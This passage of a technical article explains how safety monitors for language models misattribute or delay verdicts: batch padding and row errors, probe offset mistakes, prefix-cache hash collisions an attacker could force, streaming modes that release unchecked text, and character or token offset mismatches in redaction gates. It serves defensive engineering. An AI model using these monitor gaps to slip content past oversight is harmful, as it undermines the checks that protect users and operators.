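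Mixed batches caused a similar problem in Hugging Face's text-generation-inference server. According to pull request 1676, which fixed it, the server tried to apply an empty grammar to requests that had no grammar, which stopped generation with an error.

All these faults affected the format of answers, so failed generation or broken JSON could reveal them. A misplaced "allow" leaves no such sign.

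### Where a classifier reads its verdict

A classifier can use the right row and still read the wrong position within it. Many classifiers built on language models process text from left to right, so only their internal state at the last token reflects the whole text, and they compute the verdict from that state.

Texts in a batch have different lengths, so some programs add padding tokens to the shorter ones. Suppose the longest text has six tokens and another is "I will hurt you", with one token per word:

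| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the right | I | will | hurt | you | (pad) | (pad) |
| Padding on the left | (pad) | (pad) | I | will | hurt | you |

A program that always reads position 5 works if the padding is on the left, but if the padding is on the right, it computes the verdict from a padding token. Another program might subtract 1 from the text's length and read position 3. This works with padding on the right, but with padding on the left it reads the state at "will", so the verdict covers only "I will". The classifier may reasonably label those two words harmless, and the gate will then release the threat.

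An incorrect length has the same effect. If a row still has the length of an earlier 50-token text, a new 200-token text in that row will get a verdict on only its first 50 tokens. vLLM passes each prompt's length to the code that computes a classifier's result, and copies the length when a request moves to another row. It pads prompts with a number outside the model's vocabulary, so no real token can be mistaken for padding.

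Hugging Face's Transformers library documents a case in which its GPT-2 classifier cannot find the right position. The classifier normally reads the last token that is not padding. If a program supplies embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) instead of tokens, the library cannot detect padding, so the classifier reads the last position in every row. If the padding is on the right, every shorter text in the batch gets a verdict computed from padding.

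Padding also made vLLM read the wrong row when choosing tokens. zhougit86 (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix native Triton top-k/top-p kernel assumes contiguous logits*, found that the code calculated each row's starting position from the vocabulary size and ignored any padding at the end of a row. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and each row has room for 128. Row 4 begins at position 4 × 128 = 512, but the faulty code would start at 4 × 100 = 400. Row 3 occupies positions 384 to 511, so all 100 values the code reads for row 4 would come from row 3. vLLM merged the fix, pull request 42739, in May 2026. The bug affected token selection, but code that reads safety scores from a padded array could make the same mistake.

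### Activation probes

Some monitors use a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token). The probe adds little compute because the main model has already computed the activations. However, an inference engine may store the activations of many requests in one flat array, with one row per token rather than one per request.

To separate the requests, the engine keeps a list of offsets marking where each one starts. Modular's documentation page *fill invalid topk kernel* describes such a list with one more entry than there are requests, the extra one marking the end of the last request. The batch record in vLLM's *input batch* also stores starting positions.

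Suppose P has a five-token prompt, R is adding one token to its answer, and S has a three-token prompt. The offsets are 0, 5, 6 and 9. A probe that scores each request at its latest token subtracts 1 from each offset after the first, which gives positions 4, 5 and 8. At the next step, each request adds one token, and the offsets become 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the probe uses these new offsets with the old activations, it reads positions 0, 1 and 2, which all belong to P's prompt. R and S then get scores based on P's text, and P's score covers only its first token. All three positions exist in the array, so the program reports no error.

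The flat array may have padding too, and vLLM records the number of tokens both with and without it. If the engine padded these nine tokens to 16, a probe that read the array's final position for S would get padding at position 15 instead of S's last token at position 8. If a probe averages over all of a request's tokens, an offset that is wrong by one adds a token from a neighbouring request to the average.

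### Prefix caching and hash collisions

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. With prefix caching, an engine saves its intermediate results for that text and reuses them for other prompts that begin the same way. vLLM divides each prompt into blocks of tokens and computes a hash, a number derived from the content, for each block. Each hash is computed partly from the previous block's hash, so it depends on the block and all the tokens before it. If the hash matches a saved one, vLLM reuses the saved results.

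If two different texts have the same hash, which is called a collision, the engine continues one prompt with results computed from another. CVE's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker might cause this. vLLM used Python's built-in `hash()` function, and Python 3.12 gave the value `None` a constant hash, which made vLLM's hashes easier to predict. An attacker who knew a prompt in use could find a colliding one and send it first, so that vLLM would save the wrong results for later requests. The entry rates the severity low, at 2.6 out of 10, and lists no known exploitation. vLLM addressed the problem in version 0.7.2.

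Accidental collisions are extremely unlikely. A GitHub advisory (2025) estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages and an average prompt length of 300. This agrees with a calculation for a 64-bit hash: 2⁶⁴ / (50,000 × 300) ≈ 1.2 trillion. At a million requests a day, a trillion requests would take about 2,700 years. The estimate assumes evenly distributed hashes, so it does not apply when an attacker searches for a collision.

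In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a developer proposed replacing `hash()` with SHA-256 as a stronger defence. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function with no known practical way to find collisions. For a 50,000-token prompt, the change raised the hashing time from 0.83 to 3.64 ms on an Apple M2 computer.

The advisory concerns generated answers, but a language model used as a safety monitor may run on the same kind of engine. After a collision, the monitor would judge an output partly from another text's saved results. The verdict would still carry the correct identifier, so the gate could not detect the error. A company that caches verdicts to avoid checking the same text twice faces a similar risk. It should look up cached verdicts by a cryptographic hash of the full text and the policy version.

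### Small differences caused by rounding

A score can change slightly with the batch even when every row, position and cached result is correct. Computers round decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. An engine may divide its calculations differently for a batch of 4 than for a batch of 40. The same text might then score 0.4999 in one batch and 0.5001 in the other, and with a threshold of 0.5 the verdict would change from "allow" to "block". Each score still comes from its own text, so this is not misattribution.

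Engineers can usually tell the difference by scoring each text alone and comparing the result with its score in the batch. Rounding normally changes a score only slightly. A row error can change it completely, and the wrong score may match another request's, as S's 0.03 matched Q's. A score read from the wrong position may not match any other request's. If padding is the cause, though, the error should disappear when the text runs alone, because a single text needs no padding.

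## Streaming text: when it is checked and when it is released

Most chat products stream their answers, showing the beginning while the model is still writing the rest. One answer then needs many verdicts, each covering only the text written so far. The gate can hold text until a check passes, release it immediately and check it afterwards, or score every token before releasing it.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, and tokens 230 to 250 of its answer form a harmful sentence. One monitor checks the answer in chunks of 200 tokens and takes 0.1 seconds per check. Another scores every token in a few milliseconds and recognises the harm at token 240, halfway through the sentence. What the user receives depends on the gate:

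| Gate | First text appears | Harmful sentence starts to appear | Answer stops | Tokens released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds each chunk until its check passes | 4.1 s | never | 8.1 s | 200 |
| Releases text at once and checks each chunk later | 0.02 s | 4.6 s | 8.1 s | 405 |
| Scores each token before releasing it | 0.02 s | 4.6 s | 4.8 s | 239 |

Holding the chunks keeps the user from seeing any of the harmful sentence, but the screen stays empty for four seconds. Releasing them immediately gives the user the complete sentence about three seconds before the verdict arrives. Scoring each token lets the first ten tokens through, because the detector needs part of the sentence to recognise the harm.

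### Holding text until a check passes

According to Microsoft, Azure OpenAI by default collects text in a buffer, runs the filter on it, and then either sends the chunk or returns an error. It repeats this until the answer ends. Microsoft recommends this mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for applications that cannot remove text already on the screen.

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, also holds text by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode. For Bedrock's agents, developers can set the length of a chunk. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters and shows that setting it to 3 splits the word "Agent" into " Age" and "nt". A monitor that checked one chunk at a time could not properly assess a word or sentence split between chunks.

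NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, deals with this by showing the monitor some of the earlier text again. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives defaults of 200 tokens for a chunk and 50 for the repeated context:

| Check | Tokens the monitor reads | Tokens the gate can release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | 1–200 |
| 2 | 151–400 | 201–400 |
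| 3 | 351–600 | 401–600 |

Suppose a threat runs from tokens 180 to 220. The first check covers only about half of it and may reasonably pass it. The second check covers all of it and blocks, so the user never receives tokens 201 to 400. But the gate already released tokens 180 to 200 after the first check, so even a gate that holds every chunk can release the beginning of a harmful passage. If the threat began at token 120, the second check would also miss its first 31 tokens.

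Larger chunks make the monitor less likely to miss a violation that crosses a chunk boundary, but they increase the wait. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. It suggests 128 tokens for a faster response, at a greater risk of missing violations that cross a boundary. NVIDIA's documentation also has a low-latency example with chunks of 50 tokens and 20 tokens of context, and a safety-first example with chunks of 300 tokens and 75 tokens of context.

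AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a library that connects applications to language models, describes text from Azure arriving slowly and in big chunks. It reports that some users solved this by switching Azure's filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". The text then appears smoothly because the service no longer waits for the filter. A developer who only wants to fix the display may not realise that users can now see text before the filter has checked it.

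### Releasing text before its check

Azure and Bedrock release unchecked text only if a customer chooses that mode. Once a developer turns on streaming for output checks in NeMo Guardrails, it releases text before checking it unless the developer changes the `stream_first` setting from `True`. A team that moves from Bedrock to NeMo and keeps the defaults on both would start releasing text before it is checked.

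In Bedrock's asynchronous mode, the user receives each chunk as soon as it is available while the guardrail scans it in the background. If the guardrail finds harmful content, it blocks later chunks. AWS warns that this mode cannot mask sensitive information. A phone number, for example, may already be on the user's screen by the time the scan finishes. The setting's value is "ASYNCHRONOUS" in one interface, while AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) lists "async" for another.

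NVIDIA has described `stream_first: True` in two ways. In its blog post, users receive tokens as the model generates them, and the check starts when 200 have accumulated. In its current documentation, the system waits for 200 tokens, sends them all, and only then runs the check. In the harmful-sentence example, the verdict arrives at 8.1 seconds either way, but the sentence would begin to appear at 4.6 seconds according to the blog post and at 8.0 seconds according to the documentation. Developers should test which applies to the version they run, since it changes how long harmful text stays on screen before the block.

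When a check fails, NeMo sends an error object and ends the stream. The example object in NVIDIA's blog post has four fields: a message, an error type, the name of the rail and the code "content_blocked". None gives the position of the harmful text. NVIDIA leaves the application to handle text the user has already received. If the application removes only the latest chunk, it can leave behind the beginning of a harmful passage that started in the 50 tokens of context.

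### Offsets in Azure's asynchronous filter

Azure's asynchronous filter does give positions in its separate verdict messages, which Microsoft calls annotations. An annotation applies only to text the service has already sent, and several can cover the same text. If the filter finds a violation, the service sends a blocking signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content.

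Each annotation has three offsets, which are positions in the text:

- `start_offset` and `end_offset` mark the range that this annotation covers.
- `check_offset` marks how much of the text the filter has fully checked. It never decreases, and any later annotation must end beyond it.

`check_offset` marks the checked frontier, the point up to which every required monitor has finished. It can be far behind `end_offset`, because one category of the filter may finish before another. All three offsets count characters from the beginning of the prompt.

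Microsoft shows two sample streams, with timestamps from August and November 2023. One answers "What is color?" and passes. The other answers a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and ends in a block. They contain these annotations:

| Request | Annotation | Result | `check_offset` | `start_offset` | `end_offset` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is color?" | during the answer | safe in four categories | 44 | 44 | 198 |
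| "What is color?" | after "stop" | safe in four categories | 506 | 44 | 571 |
| "Hey Jude" lyrics | first | safe in four categories | 65 | 65 | 1056 |
| "Hey Jude" lyrics | second | blocked as protected material | 65 | 65 | 1056 |

The four categories are hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

#### Reading past the "stop" message

In the color example, the service sends a message with the finish reason "stop", then one more annotation before the stream ends. A programmer might close the connection at "stop", since no more text will come. The client would then have only one of the sample's annotations, which ends at character 198, and no verdict on the remaining 373 characters, about 71% of the range from 44 to 571.

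This mistake does no harm in the sample because the last annotation is also safe. If the last annotation were a block, the client would miss it because it had already stopped listening. The client would leave the harmful text on the screen and record the answer as complete, even though the monitor had caught the violation and the service had sent the verdict.

The last annotation's range runs to 571, but its `check_offset` is 506, and the stream ends without another annotation. A client that waits for `check_offset` to reach the end of the text would wait forever. It is unclear from Microsoft's definitions whether the end of the stream clears the last 65 characters. A cautious client could treat them as unchecked, but it would then never fully clear an answer like this one.

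#### Two annotations for the same text

In the lyrics example, the first annotation marks characters 65 to 1056 as safe in all four categories. The second blocks the same characters because the filter recognised protected material. Both are correct, since song lyrics can be free of hate and violence and still be under copyright.

A client that takes the first annotation as final would mark 991 characters of lyrics as safe. This could easily happen if the client stores one verdict per range and ignores repeats, because the second annotation would look like a duplicate. The client could tell from the first annotation's `check_offset`, which is still 65, that the filter has not finished with the text after that point. It can avoid the mistake by storing results by both range and category and letting any block override the safe results.

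The following client handles both samples. It assumes one candidate answer per request:

```python
checked = 0                      # the checked frontier
blocked = False

for message in stream:           # continue past "stop"
    for choice in message["choices"]:
        show(choice.get("delta", {}).get("content", ""))

        offsets = choice.get("content_filter_offsets")
        if offsets:
            checked = max(checked, offsets["check_offset"])

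        if choice["finish_reason"] == "content_filter":
            blocked = True
            remove_displayed_text()
```

The loop runs until the stream ends, so it also reads the annotation that arrives after "stop". Only `check_offset` moves the frontier, so the first "safe" result for the lyrics clears nothing beyond character 65. If the connection breaks early, `blocked` will still be `False`, but `checked` will show where the text without a final verdict begins.

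### How much text the user sees before a verdict

A simple formula estimates how much text appears while the gate waits for a verdict:

exposed text ≈ output rate × verdict delay

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ADTGuard* that Qwen3-8B, an open model with roughly 8 billion parameters, takes about 18.8 ms to generate each token on one A800 GPU, or about 53 tokens per second. At this rate, the model writes about two tokens during the 36 ms check of Yu and colleagues' monitor. During the 10 seconds that a reasoning monitor can take, it writes about 530 tokens, which is more than a page of text.

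The delay also includes the time before the check begins. If a monitor checks chunks of 200 tokens, a harmful sentence at the start of a chunk goes unchecked until almost 200 more tokens have been generated. If harm is equally likely to begin anywhere in the chunk, the average wait is 100 tokens. A 68 ms check adds 3.6 tokens, so the average exposure is about 104 tokens. Making the monitor twice as fast would save fewer than two tokens. Reducing the chunk to 50 tokens would save an average of 75, although the monitor would have less context for each verdict.

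Azure's limit of about 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens of English, which the same model takes 4.7 seconds to write. In that time, someone who reads four words per second would read about 19 words, while a program receiving the text would have all 1,000 characters.

Microsoft advises customers who use the asynchronous filter to remove flagged text from the screen. This limits further harm, but by then the user may have read the text or taken a screenshot, a voice assistant may have spoken it, and other software may have saved it or acted on it. In the lyrics example, the service sent all 991 characters before it blocked them. Microsoft also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment may not cover protected material that the filter flags only after release, so a late verdict can have legal consequences even if the text disappears within seconds.

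All these verdicts arrive late, but they are not misattributed as long as the client applies them to the right text. A faster monitor or smaller chunks would reduce the delay but would not help a client that stops reading too early or ignores the second annotation.

### Scoring each token before release

A gate can avoid most of the delay if the monitor scores every token as the model writes it, but it is easy to match a score to the wrong token. When a language model reads token 80, it produces token 81 at the end of the same forward pass. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a detector built into the model, explains that the score from this pass covers the text up to and including token 80. The program therefore receives the score for token 80 together with token 81.

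If the gate pairs each new token with the verdict for the previous one, it releases token 81 because of token 80's verdict. Suppose the harm becomes recognisable at token 105. The gate would release token 105 because tokens 1 to 104 scored low. The high score would arrive one pass later and stop token 106 instead.

Wei and colleagues' detector, ADTGuard, holds each new token until the model's next pass has scored it. The last token needs an extra pass because the model would not otherwise process it. Wei and colleagues included this pass in their time measurements.

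Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should give a verdict after each token. Yu and colleagues argue that the meaning is still fragmentary at that point, which leads to unstable decisions and false alarms, so their monitor checks at the end of each sentence. *FreoStream* (2026) also points out that a monitor cannot see the tokens still to come. After "To stop it, kill", the next words could be "the process" or someone's name. Detectors that score each token have to learn when to wait for more evidence, and this depends largely on how researchers label the training data.

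### The Streaming Content Monitor

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor, a separate language model that runs alongside the one writing the answer. At each step, the monitor reads the prompt and the answer so far and estimates whether the newest token contributes to harm.

Training it required labels for individual tokens, so they created FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a program then marked every noun, verb and adjective as harmful and left words such as "of" and "the" unmarked. In "steal the red car", it would mark "steal", "red" and "car", although "red" has nothing to do with the harm. The labels therefore identify harmful sentences, but only roughly identify the harmful words within them.

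The monitor stops the answer after flagging *k* tokens. In the main tests, *k* was 4, and the tokens did not have to be consecutive. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but also lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught.

The largest version scored 97.5 on macro F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall, averaged over harmful and harmless answers. Li, Sheng and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier of the same size on complete answers, then applied it to unfinished ones. It scored 78.6 and wrongly flagged about 37% of harmless answers. This supports their view that a monitor for unfinished text needs training on unfinished text.

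On average, the Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% of a typical one is about 75 words, which may still contain several harmful sentences. Li, Sheng and colleagues do not report how many milliseconds the monitor adds.

### Kelp

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attached a smaller detector, with about 20 million parameters, directly to the model that writes the answer. Like the probes described earlier, Kelp reads the model's activations. It also keeps a running memory of the evidence, so each score depends on the whole answer up to that point.

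Kelp needs only one training label for each answer. It learns to treat the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and to give the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, training discourages sudden changes in the harm score. It also discourages any fall in the score, because a harmless ending does not make an earlier threat safe.

It is usually reasonable to assume that a response begins harmlessly. When Li, Wu and colleagues asked a language model to find the first harmful word in each response, that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of cases. In those cases, however, Kelp learns from its training labels to ignore real harm.

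Kelp was tested on StreamGuardBench, a collection of 268,000 prompts and responses from ten models. One test used only the verdict at each answer's final token. A stricter streaming test counted an answer as flagged if any token triggered an alarm. On prompts from the WildGuard dataset, a version of Kelp without the special training had an F1 score for harmful answers of 84.3 on the first test but only 50.9 on the second. A single false alarm is enough to stop a long answer, so a detector that is accurate at the final token can still be unusable during streaming. With the special training, the streaming score rose to 83.3.

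Kelp increased the time to write 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, adding about 0.42 ms per token. In a comparison with other safety methods, it reduced the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%, but the researchers replaced every flagged answer with a refusal. A streaming product cannot do this once the user has received part of the answer, so the 2.0% does not measure users' exposure to harmful text.

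### ADTGuard

ADTGuard also reads the activations of the model that writes the answer, but it chooses four of the model's layers for each token instead of always reading the same one. It has about 16 million trainable parameters and, like Kelp, is trained on one label per answer.

Its training labels change over five rounds. In the first round, every token of a harmful answer counts as fully harmful. After each round, the program looks at where the detector's own score rose and moves the labels towards that pattern. The target for token *t* is

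*q*ₜ = β + (1 − β) *c*ₜ

where *c*ₜ is the share of the total rise in score that had occurred by token *t*, and β falls from 1 to 0 over the five rounds. Suppose the scores for a four-token answer were 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Half of the rise had occurred by the third token and all of it by the fourth, so *c* is 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.25, the new targets are 0.25, 0.25, 0.625 and 1. When β reaches 0, the first two tokens count as harmless.

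This reduced false alarms. On 1,000 answers to prompts from S-Eval, another safety dataset, a version that labelled every token of a harmful answer as harmful wrongly stopped 137 of 467 safe answers. With the changing labels, it wrongly stopped 38, but the number of harmful answers it missed rose from 10 to 31 out of 533.

ADTGuard added about 2.33 ms per token. For 1,024 tokens, total time rose about 12%, from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds. This is more than Kelp's overhead, but the tests ran on different GPUs, so the figures are not directly comparable. Both delays are much shorter than the wait for a 200-token chunk.

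Wei and colleagues also retrained and tested Kelp, with much lower results than its creators reported:

| Streaming F1 | Kelp, tested by its creators | Kelp, tested by Wei and colleagues | ADTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard prompts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 85.9 |
| S-Eval prompts | 92.5 | 88.3 | 93.6 |

Both teams used answers from Qwen3-8B, but Wei and colleagues attached the detectors to the base version of the model, which had not been trained for chat. That may explain part of the difference. ADTGuard's advantage over Kelp on WildGuard prompts is about 26 points in Wei and colleagues' results, but less than 3 when ADTGuard is compared with the figures Kelp's creators reported.

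The Streaming Content Monitor's results also depend heavily on the test. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 74.5 for it on harmful answers from three public datasets, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. Kelp scored 73.2 in the same comparison. A company should test a detector on its own model's answers before relying on a published score.

### Where the harm begins

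The harm may begin before the token that triggers the alarm. An alarm at token 80 is based on a score for tokens 1 to 80, and the evidence may have started to build up at token 30. If the Streaming Content Monitor flagged tokens 30, 45, 62 and 80, it would stop the answer at the fourth flag, after the user had received the first three flagged tokens. Kelp and ADTGuard build up evidence in memory, so their scores may rise gradually from token 30 and cross the threshold only at token 80.

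A gate can check every token before release and still let harmful text through, as one of ADTGuard's test cases shows. A user asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight, and the model began to list them. The score first passed the threshold at token 105, a formatting mark. The gate withheld that token and the remaining 131, including six more suggestions, but the user had already received four. The verdict delay in the exposure formula was zero, but the detector needed more evidence. Wei and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often such exposure occurs.

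Alarms can also come too early. Fang and colleagues asked people to mark the first harmful token in 300 responses. The Streaming Content Monitor and another token-level detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to stop answers before the marked positions. Fang and colleagues suggest that these detectors react to keywords, which would make them stop some harmless answers too. But an early alarm can be useful. Li, Sheng and colleagues describe an answer that condemns poaching and then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide. Their monitor treated "However" as a sign of the harmful content that followed. Kavumba and colleagues designed their detector to give this kind of early warning by predicting whether the likely continuations are harmful.

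The usual benchmark scores do not distinguish these cases. Streaming F1 counts a harmful answer as detected whether the alarm comes at token 20 or token 200. ADTGuard's training labels do not show which case applies either, because they come from the detector's own scores, and Wei and colleagues had no human labels for where harm began.

A gate should therefore record that the verdict covers tokens 1 to 80 and store the alarm position separately. If it recorded only token 80, an application might remove the text from there on and leave tokens 30 to 79 on the screen. In the ridicule example, deleting everything from token 105 would remove none of the four suggestions the user had received. Text that scored low earlier may still be unsafe to keep, because later words can change its meaning. Unless another check can locate the harmful passage, the application should remove the whole answer.

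## Which characters or tokens a verdict covers

Some verdicts apply to only part of an output. A monitor might report that characters 6 to 10 of a reply contain a PIN, so that the gate can mask those characters and release the rest. The gate will mask the right ones only if it counts in the same unit as the monitor, from the same starting point and in the same version of the text.

### Bytes, UTF-16 units and code points

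Unicode, the standard for digital text, gives each character a number called a code point. UTF-8 stores a code point in one to four bytes, and UTF-16 in one or two 16-bit units. Python counts string positions in code points, JavaScript and Java in UTF-16 units, and Go and Rust in UTF-8 bytes.

All three counts agree for plain English text, but an emoji such as 🎉 is one code point, two UTF-16 units or four bytes. Suppose a model replies "🎉 PIN 4821 is yours". Positions start at 0, and the end is the position just after the last digit:

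| Unit | Start of "4821" | End of "4821" | What Python selects with these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code points | 6 | 10 | "4821" |
| UTF-16 units | 7 | 11 | "821 " |
| UTF-8 bytes | 9 | 13 | "1 is" |

If the monitor reports bytes and the gate is a Python program, the mask lands three characters too late:

```python
text = "🎉 PIN 4821 is yours"
start, end = 9, 13                # the monitor's byte offsets

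print(text[:start] + "****" + text[end:])
# 🎉 PIN 482**** yours

data = text.encode("utf-8")
start = len(data[:start].decode("utf-8"))    # 6
end = len(data[:end].decode("utf-8"))        # 10
```

The monitor found the PIN, but the user still sees three of its four digits. A second emoji at the beginning would increase the error to six characters and leave the whole PIN visible. Tests that use only plain English would not reveal this error. The last three lines convert the byte offsets correctly. If an offset falls inside a character, `decode` raises an error, which is safer than masking the wrong text.

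What a reader sees as one character can be several code points. A thumbs-up emoji with a skin tone is two, and a family emoji can be five or more. Pull request 23037 for LiteLLM's redaction guardrail cut restored text into pieces of equal length to fit it back into a stream, and an automated reviewer warned that a cut could fall inside a visible character. firestaerter3 replied that the risk was very low because the restored values are typically Latin names and numbers. A client that joins the pieces would still display the character correctly, but a monitor that reads each piece separately would process only part of the character at a time.

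### Where the count begins

Suppose the user asked "What is my PIN?", which has 15 characters, and the monitor counts from the start of the question. It reports the PIN at 21 to 25. The reply has only 19 characters, so a gate that counts from the start of the reply finds nothing there. Python raises no error and adds the mask at the end, producing "🎉 PIN 4821 is yours****".

Azure's asynchronous filter counts character positions from the start of the prompt. The gate can correct for this by subtracting the position where the reply begins, but that may not equal the length of the user's question. In Microsoft's example, the user's question, "What is color?", has 14 characters, but the first annotation starts at 44. The other 30 characters presumably belong to text the user did not type, such as system instructions. Subtracting only 14 would leave every position off by 30.

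An interface option can also move the starting point. Some completion services have an `echo` setting that returns the prompt before the answer. The release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0* list a fix for streamed token offsets when this setting is on, but don't describe the error.

An answer may also have several parts, each with its own position 0. Anthropic's interface divides answers into numbered blocks, so the model's reasoning can be in block 0 and its reply in block 1. *fix(presidio): handle Anthropic native SSE bytes in streaming unmask hook*, an earlier attempt by firestaerter3 to repair LiteLLM's guardrail, at first joined the text from a stream and sent it on as block 0. The automated reviewer pointed out that this could give a reply the reasoning's block number. firestaerter3 changed the code to keep the original number, then stopped it from merging text from different blocks. A gate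 that receives "characters 10 to 20" for such an answer also needs the block number.

### Token 50 in two tokenizers

Language models divide text into tokens with a component called a tokenizer. Different models often have different tokenizers, so the model that writes an answer (the generator) and the monitor may divide it differently. Here is a hypothetical example for "Call Katarzyna at home", with tokens numbered from 0:

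| Characters | Text | Generator's token | Monitor's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | "Call" | 0 | 0 |
| 4–8 | " Kat" | 1 | 1 |
| 8–10 | "ar" | 2 | 1 |
| 10–14 | "zyna" | 3 | 1 |
| 14–17 | " at" | 4 | 2 |
| 17–22 | " home" | 5 | 3 |

The monitor flags its token 1, which contains the whole name. If the gate masks the generator's token 1, it hides " Kat" and leaves "arzyna" visible.

The difference grows with the length of the text. Suppose the generator's tokens average 4 characters and the monitor's average 3.2. The monitor's first 50 tokens then cover 160 characters, while the generator's first 50 cover 200. A gate that treats these as the same 50 tokens releases 40 characters that the monitor has not checked. At 500 tokens, it releases 400 unchecked characters.

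Character offsets solve this because both programs can refer to the same text. The gate first converts the monitor's token to characters 4 to 14, then finds every generator token that overlaps them:

```python
def overlapping(tokens, start, end):
    return [i for i, (s, e) in enumerate(tokens)
            if s < end and e > start]

generator = [(0, 4), (4, 8), (8, 10), (10, 14), (14, 17), (17, 22)]
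print(overlapping(generator, 4, 14))    # [1, 2, 3]
```

A span may begin or end in the middle of a token. The gate should block any token that overlaps a flagged span, even partly, but should release only tokens that lie completely inside an approved span. For example, if the monitor has approved characters 0 to 9, the gate should hold the generator's token 2, which covers characters 8 to 10.

Many tokenizers can list the character offsets of each token, and vLLM added token offsets to some of its interfaces in version 0.25.0. Some tokenizers can split an emoji's bytes between two tokens, and then only byte offsets describe the boundary exactly. The monitor's input may begin with instructions for the monitor, so the first token of the answer could be token 300 of that input.

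The gate should keep the tokens that the generator produced instead of tokenizing the finished text again. A model can write a word as several short tokens even though its own tokenizer would encode the same word as one, so the generated and re-tokenized lists can have different lengths.

### Positions from an edited text

LiteLLM's redaction guardrail has to store the original value behind each placeholder that Presidio inserts. Presidio reports where it found personal data in the original prompt, then where the placeholders are in the edited prompt. Because of a bug, LiteLLM used the second set of positions to look up the values in the original prompt.

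Consider this prompt before and after Presidio edits it:

- Original: "Ann called Bob at noon today"
- Edited: "\<PERSON\> called \<PERSON\> at noon today"

Bob's name is at characters 11 to 14 in the original, but its placeholder is at 16 to 24 in the edited version. Characters 16 to 24 of the original are "t noon t". If LiteLLM saved that text as the value behind Bob's placeholder, a model's answer that Bob is free would reach the user as "t noon t is free".

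As it went along, LiteLLM also replaced each placeholder with a longer one that had a random suffix. Each replacement shifted the text after it, so later lookups could be off by even more. In pull request 23037, firestaerter3 changed the code to read the values from the original prompt, using the positions Presidio had found there.

The same pull request made the program edit from right to left, because an edit moves only the text after it. In the example, replacing Ann's name first adds five characters and moves the start of Bob's name from 11 to 16. Replacing characters 11 to 14 then gives "\<PERSON\> ca\<PERSON\>d Bob at noon today", which damages a harmless word and leaves Bob's name in the prompt. If the program replaces Bob's name first, Ann's name stays at 0 to 3.

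#### Two phone numbers in one prompt

To find the original value behind a placeholder, the new code matched entries in Presidio's two lists by type, such as "phone number". The automated reviewer described a prompt with phone number A at position 10 and phone number B at position 26. If one list had them in the order B, A and the other had A, B, the code would save number B under A's placeholder. The model's answer could then give the user the wrong number with no sign of the error.

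firestaerter3 replied that the code sorted both lists from right to left and used each entry only once, so the pairs would match. A test with two names and two phone numbers in the same prompt had worked. This answers the reviewer's example, but the method still depends on both lists having the same entries. If one list contained an extra phone number, for instance because Presidio had found two overlapping matches and replaced only one, the later pairs could be wrong. An identifier for each piece of personal data would avoid the need to match by order.

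#### Searching for the text instead

A program can avoid offsets by searching for the placeholder itself. LiteLLM does this when it restores values in the model's answer, but models sometimes change the placeholder. firestaerter3 found that models treated the angle brackets as markup and removed them, leaving only a random suffix such as "_8c971c39-ac2". If the code could not find the whole placeholder, it searched for the suffix alone.

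The reviewer objected that the suffix might also occur elsewhere. If a tool returned a file called "reports_550e8400-e29.csv" and a placeholder had the same suffix, the code would insert someone's personal data into the file name. Random suffixes make this unlikely, but a safety gate that searches for an ordinary flagged word would often find several copies, and it could mask a harmless one and miss the one the monitor flagged.

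Streaming can also split one placeholder across two pieces. firestaerter3's first solution held the entire answer until the model had finished, so users who turned on restoration lost the benefit of streaming. The replacement for pull request 23037 uses a smaller buffer that carries unfinished text over to the next piece.

### Several tokens in one step

A language model normally produces one token per forward pass. Speculative decoding speeds this up with a smaller draft model, which guesses the next few tokens for the main model to check. *Diving into speculative decoding training support for vLLM with Speculators v0.3.0* (Schmitt-Ulms, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the main model the verifier and describes tools for training draft models. Training a separate draft model for each language model can be difficult and slow.

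Suppose the draft model proposes "Paris", "is", "the" and "largest". The main model processes all four tokens in one pass. It accepts the first three and replaces "largest" with "capital". The answer gains four tokens in one step. If the main model had accepted all four proposed tokens, it could have added a fifth.

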